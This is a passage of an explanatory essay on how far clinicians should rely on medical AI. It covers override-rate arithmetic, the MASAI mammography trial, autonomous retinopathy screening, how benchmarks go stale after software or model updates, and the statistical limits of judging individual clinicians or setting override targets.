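Suppose clinicians correct half of the AI's errors and change 1% of its right answers to wrong ones. In 10,000 cases, an AI that is 90% accurate makes 1,000 errors. Clinicians correct 500 and add 90, which raises accuracy to 94.1%. This can happen even if the clinicians would do worse than the AI on their own. An AI that is 99.9% accurate makes only 10 errors, so clinicians correct 5 and add about 100, which lowers accuracy to about 99%.

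Emanuel uses 99.9% in his interview with Southwick, and at that accuracy his conclusion is hard to avoid unless the few errors that clinicians catch are much more serious than the ones they add. With these rates for clinicians, though, review reduces errors until the AI is about 98% accurate. The second premise therefore describes how people have used AI so far, which may change with better tools or training. The trial by Everett and colleagues gives some reason to expect that it can.

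### Replies from physicians

The American Medical Association mainly disputes that the five tasks amount to medical care. Its chief executive, John Whyte, conceded on LinkedIn that Emanuel might be right about the tasks, but wrote that "medicine is not a collection of tasks". In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, he asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. The AMA represents physicians, so it too has an interest in the outcome.

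Whyte's reply is a good argument for keeping a physician involved with the patient, but it doesn't show that the physician should make the final diagnosis if the AI is right more often. A physician could examine the patient, explain the options and find out what the patient wants, and still accept the AI's diagnosis almost every time.

Sumant Ranji's objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* bears more directly on the evidence. He argues that research on healthcare quality has repeatedly found that better scores on a step in care don't always lead to better care. In the Kenyan trial, his example, the records improved but the rate of treatment failure didn't. The objection applies equally to rubric scores, and so to the claim that physicians in the 2023 trial harmed anyone by scoring below GPT-4. But the Kenyan trial compared clinicians with and without AI. Neither it nor the two trials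 with written cases tested whether patients do better when a clinician reviews the AI's advice than when the AI decides alone.

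## In which parts of medicine are the benchmarks valid, and for what uses?

A hospital that wants to compare its clinicians with a benchmark of optimal reliance should first check six conditions:

1. Researchers know what happened to nearly every patient, or can put limits on what they don't know.
2. The reference standard doesn't depend on what the AI or the clinician decided.
3. Treatment doesn't change the outcome that serves as the right answer.
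4. The people involved agree on how much worse one kind of error is than the other.
5. Researchers can observe the clinician's unaided judgement.
6. The AI version, the equipment and the mix of patients match those in use today.

Few settings meet all six. This table gives rough ratings for typical studies in seven settings, and a better-designed study could improve on some of them. (With language models, researchers must also decide what counts as a disagreement.)

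| Setting | Outcomes known | Independent standard | Treatment leaves the answer unchanged | Error costs agreed | Unaided judgement observed | Same AI and patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening mammography | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Partly | In some trials | Often not |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Rarely | Often not |
| Skin lesions | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | In reader studies | No |
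| CT for pulmonary embolism | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Sepsis prediction | Partly | No | No | No | In silent tests | Often not |
| Medication alerts | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Treatment choice | No | No | No | No | Sometimes | Partly |

### Which condition fails where

Screening mammography comes closest to meeting all the conditions. Biopsies show which recalled women have cancer, registries record most of the cancers that screening missed, and nobody treats a woman before her diagnosis. Its main weakness is that the equipment and software keep changing. Programmes also differ in how many false alarms they accept. Radiologists using standard reading recalled 1.9% of women in Sweden's MASAI trial, but 3.8% in a large German study that *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes.

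Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. A reading centre can grade every photograph, whether or not the AI flagged it. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of standard in three studies with over 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for the AI's manufacturer.

The optimal override rate still depends on how severe disease must be for the AI's flag to count as correct. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* covers 1,051 patients, of whom the AI flagged 271. About 110 of those had some retinopathy, but only 25 had disease serious enough for a referral. A clinician who judged every flag perfectly would therefore reject 59% of them if any retinopathy counted, and 91% if only disease needing a referral did. The AI missed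 none of the 25 serious cases, but 15 of the patients it cleared lacked complete verification. If all 15 needed a referral, which is unlikely, its sensitivity would be 63% instead of 100%.

For skin lesions, the main problem is missing outcomes, because doctors usually biopsy only the lesions that worry them. Reader studies avoid this by using images with known diagnoses, but this makes the mix of cases artificial, as it was in the study of the 223 dermatologists.

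The log of CT scans for pulmonary embolism does not record the radiologists' unaided judgement, and the few repeat scans cannot replace an independent standard. A panel could fix part of this by rereading a random sample of the original scans without seeing the AI's answer.

Sepsis labels depend partly on what clinicians order, and early treatment can prevent the organ failure that defines the disease. Temporarily hiding the alerts would show how clinicians decide without them, but it wouldn't correct either problem with the labels.

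Medication alerts appear after the prescriber has entered an order, so the log contains the prescriber's unaided judgement, which most AI tools don't capture. But a prescriber who follows a good alert prevents the harm that would have shown that the alert was right.

Optimal reliance is hardest to benchmark for treatment choices, because nobody sees how a patient would have done on the alternative treatment, and patients disagree about which outcome is worse. A randomised trial can show which policy does better on average, but not whether a clinician was right to override the AI for a particular patient.

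### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial is the strongest evidence so far that AI decision support can improve screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomised 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI-supported reading worked.

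An AI called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but had instructions to look at the AI's marks on the image only at the end of their reading. The software also labelled about the top 1% of examinations as extra-high risk. Under the protocol, radiologists were to recall the women in this group unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

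*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
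| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% rarer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% rarer to 18% more common. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it passed narrowly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* carries the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group did have 11 fewer interval cancers, but chance could easily explain that difference.

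The gain in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared during follow-up. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced in that time, the two numbers should be about the same. Most were probably growing too slowly to do so, although the groups may also have differed by chance in how many women had cancer. Some would have been found at the next screening round, and others might never have harmed the woman. Hernström's team found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which makes widespread overdiagnosis less likely but doesn't rule it out.

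Slow-growing cancers also make it hard to grade a radiologist's response to the AI. Suppose the AI marks one of these cancers. If the radiologist recalls the woman and a biopsy confirms the cancer, the trial's reference standard counts the recall as correct. If the radiologist dismisses the mark and two years of follow-up pass without a diagnosis, it counts the dismissal as correct too.

### Why MASAI doesn't show optimal reliance

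The trial is good evidence about a workflow. The same 16 radiologists worked in both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so better readers can't explain the difference between the groups. Extra readings can't explain it either, since the AI group had far fewer. The radiologists must have gained something from the AI's information.

The trial can't show whether the radiologists gained as much from the AI as they could have, because they saw the risk score before they began and there is no unaided judgement of the same mammogram for comparison. It also tested the scores, the marks and the division between one and two readers together. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists more alert to high-risk examinations and less inclined to recall women with low scores, but the results can't separate this effect from that of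 the marks.

The closest figure to an override rate comes from the 655 extra-high-risk examinations. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women but recalled only 38.9% of them, rejecting about 400 flags. Hernström and colleagues take this as a sign that it is important for radiologists to have the final decision. That would follow if nearly all of the 400 women were healthy, but the published results don't include the number who had cancer.

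The whole AI group had 82 interval cancers, so at least 318 of the 400 rejections (80%) were right by the trial's standard. But a recall is worthwhile at a much lower cancer risk than 50%. At an action threshold of 5%, recalling all 400 women would have been better than recalling none if more than 20 had cancer. The researchers could narrow this down by reporting how many of the 82 interval cancers had an extra-high score.

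The radiologists' reliance may also have changed during the trial. Among the first 80,000 women, screening with AI found 20% more cancers than screening without it, but by the end of the trial the overall gain was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the AI and perhaps trusted it more after seeing the results for recalled women. Based on the published rates, screening the remaining women seems to have found about 94 cancers with AI and 58 without it. A jump that large could still be partly chance, but if their explanation is right, a benchmark study from the first year would have described radiologists who no longer worked that way by the second.

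ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, is better suited to measuring reliance. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Researchers can therefore see each radiologist's unaided judgement, the AI's result and the meeting's decision. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists did (ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). MASAI didn't compare these two approaches, so it can't show whether a different division of work would have done better still.

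### Retinopathy screening without a clinician

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first AI in any specialty to make a diagnosis on its own. In a trial with 900 patients, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that no physician reviews the retinal photograph at the point of care, and that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract. The AI decides only which patients should see a specialist, and the specialist makes the final diagnosis.

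Nobody can override such an AI during the visit, so it has no optimal override rate. It should be judged by how patients would fare without it, and many would have no eye examination. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports ACCESS, a trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21. All 81 people in the AI group had an examination during their diabetes appointment. In the control group, which received a referral to an eye care provider and some education, 22% had one within six months.

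Of the 25 young people with an abnormal AI result, 16 (64%) went to an eye care provider. The paper compares this with 22% in the control group, but the 22% appears to be the share of everyone referred, healthy or not. The number of visits was similar, with 16 in the AI group and about 18 in the control group. The AI's advantage was that all 16 visits in its group were by people with an abnormal result.

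Access can matter more than accuracy, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 100 young people have retinopathy. If the AI examines all of them with a sensitivity of 87%, and 64% of those it flags go to a specialist, about 56 see one. If 22% accept an ordinary referral, only 22 see a specialist, even if the specialist never misses anything. This assumes that the AI works as well in young people as in the trial that led to its authorisation, and that young people with retinopathy are no more likely than others to accept a referral.

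An immediate answer may help adults too. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* summarises a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients attended their referral if they got the AI's result at once, compared with 39.6% if they waited for a human grader. The difference was only just statistically significant. Evidence on accuracy outside trials is also fairly good. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a Thai programme with 7,651 patients at nine clinics, where an AI detected sight-threatening retinopathy with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, an accuracy comparable to that of specialists.

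Removing the clinician means losing continual feedback, as *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out, and these trials don't show the effect of that loss. Specialists see the patients whom the AI flags and soon notice false alarms, but they don't see the patients it clears. To check for missed disease, a programme could have a reading centre grade a random sample of cleared photographs. If the centre finds no serious disease in 300 photographs, the AI is probably missing it in fewer than 1% of the patients it clears.

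### How a benchmark expires

A benchmark measures one AI on one set of patients and machines. The best-documented failure comes from the Scottish breast screening service in Grampian. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* tested Mia, a commercial AI, on past mammograms from 55,916 women. The radiologists had recalled 5.0% of the women, but the AI would have recalled 47.7% at the manufacturer's preset threshold.

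The manufacturer then calculated a threshold for the site, but the AI's recall rate still jumped on a different date for each of four mammography machines. The AI had not changed, but the researchers found from the information stored with the images that each jump coincided with an update to that machine's software.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Women the AI would recall, by month | 8–13% | 24–39% |
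| Women the first human reader recalled, by month | 4–7% | 3–8% |

With separate thresholds for images from before and after the update, the AI would have recalled 13.0% of women and found 91.4% of the cancers that screening had detected. The first reader found 86.1% of those cancers.

The study was retrospective, so the AI's answers didn't affect anyone's care. But suppose radiologists had been using the AI and recalled 5 women in every 100, all of whom it had flagged. If it flagged 11 of the 100 before the update and 31 after, the share of flags they overrode would rise from 55% to 84%. A manager with only the override log would see a sudden rise in underuse, even though the radiologists hadn't changed what they did.

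The Scottish results suggest that checking an AI on local images takes more work than installing it, and that a hospital has to repeat the check. Installation may be fairly easy. Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, calls connecting an AI to a hospital's existing systems "a rather low bar to get started", according to Lund University.

New versions of the AI have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, 2026) compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a later one on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Of the 737 cancers found at screening, 95 scored below 10 with the old version and 48 with the new one. Under MASAI's rules, about half as many of these cancers would therefore go to a single reader, and radiologists could reasonably worry less about a low score. But the new version was no better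 at picking out interval cancers, giving the top score to 89 of 200, compared with 90 for the old version.

The Epic sepsis model changed more between versions. Wong and colleagues found that, at a setting that catches 60% of cases, 86–93% of the old version's alerts were false, depending on the health system, compared with 74–87% of the new version's. A clinician who kept rejecting alerts at the old rate could start to underuse the model. More than 100 organisations still used the old version in August 2025, so hospitals can't safely borrow each other's benchmarks even when their products have the same name.

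Results also vary between hospitals using the same version. In Wong's study, one health system needed to alert at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and another at 37. Within the Massachusetts hospitals, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A single benchmark for the whole hospital would be unfair to doctors in at least one of these settings.

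Mammography has the same problem with breast density. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* reports that Transpara's AUC fell from 0.955 in women with the least dense breasts to 0.857 in those with the densest. Prevalence also affects how often a flag is correct. At IDx-DR's accuracy, about 70% of flags are correct in a clinic where one patient in five has the disease, but only 16% are correct where one in fifty does.

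Hospitals can renew some benchmarks quickly. British radiologists who read mammograms take an annual test called PERFORMS, with difficult cases whose outcomes are known. In *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography*, researchers ran two versions of another AI, Lunit Insight MMG, on 600 of these cases and found no significant difference in accuracy. Such a test can reveal a bad update within days, but not how radiologists will respond to the new version. Because it uses a fixed set of old images, it also won't reveal a change in the hospital's own machines.

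### Which uses the evidence supports

Comparing workflows is the least demanding use of a benchmark, because researchers can randomise patients to two workflows and count outcomes the same way in both, without knowing what any clinician would have decided alone. Errors in the reference standard matter less if they affect both groups equally, although the slow-growing cancers in MASAI show that they may not. But each result applies only to the workflows compared. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines three studies into one figure but advises readers not to use it. MASAI cut most second readings, ScreenTrustCAD tested AI in place of a radiologist, and a Korean study added AI to a single reader.

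Feedback to clinicians requires reliable answers for individual cases, but a few mistakes are acceptable because the clinician can review the case and disagree. The choice of cases matters more than these occasional mistakes. A hospital that shows radiologists only the cancers they missed after overriding the AI will teach them to override less, whether or not they should. It should also show them the false alarms they avoided by overriding it and the wrong advice they accepted.

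Judging one clinician is much harder, mainly because the numbers are small. Suppose a clinician disagrees with the AI 40 times a year and overrides it in 20 of those cases. The standard error of the 50% override rate is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.08

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 35% to 65%. If the optimal rate is 40%, this clinician may be overriding too often, too rarely or at the right rate. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 384 disagreements, or nearly ten years of data, and the hospital will have replaced the AI by then.

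Rankings make the problem worse. If 30 clinicians with 40 disagreements each all have a true override rate of 50%, the highest and lowest observed rates will typically be about 66% and 34% by chance. A hospital could easily mistake that spread for differences in attitude.

It takes even more data to tell whether the overrides were good. If 12 of the clinician's 20 overrides were right, the interval for that share is roughly 40% to 80%. A large workload helps less when the disease is rare. At MASAI's rates, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year will see about 40 women with cancer. If she catches 80% of them, the interval is about 68% to 92%, much wider than the seven-point difference in sensitivity between MASAI's two groups.

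A hospital that assesses individual clinicians should therefore pool data from several years in which the AI didn't change, adjust for the mix of patients, and treat the result as a reason to review cases rather than as a final judgment.

### Override targets

Setting a target for the override rate requires everything that judging a clinician does, plus a good prediction of how clinicians will respond to the target. The easiest way to meet a limit on overrides is to accept more advice without examining the patient or the scan.

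Clinician A, from the example of 1,000 scans, could meet a limit of 25% by accepting every second piece of advice that A would otherwise have rejected. The hospital's dashboard would then show full compliance. But A would have gained only 6 of the 42 extra correct answers needed to reach the benchmark, and might have stopped looking at some of the scans.

Clinicians can also change what the log records. In Seoul, doctors cancelled prescriptions after an alert and ordered the same drug again later, and in the Kenyan clinics a fuller note could clear an alert without any change in care. A target would reward both behaviours, even when clinicians aren't trying to cheat. If a hospital asks for a provisional answer before showing the AI's, clinicians under pressure could enter the answer they expect from the AI. The disagreements would then disappear from the data, along with any information the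 clinicians might have added.

That information is most valuable when the AI goes wrong. In Grampian, the human readers' recall rate stayed steady when the AI's answers changed, which was good evidence that the women being screened hadn't changed. If those readers had been following a rule to accept 90% of the AI's flags, then with the same round figures as before, they would have recalled about 10% of women before the software update and 28% after it, nearly all of them healthy.

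A hospital that wants fewer bad overrides could ask for a second opinion on the riskiest ones instead of limiting the total number. In MASAI, one more reading for each of the roughly 400 rejected extra-high-risk flags would have added less than 1% to the radiologists' workload in the AI group.
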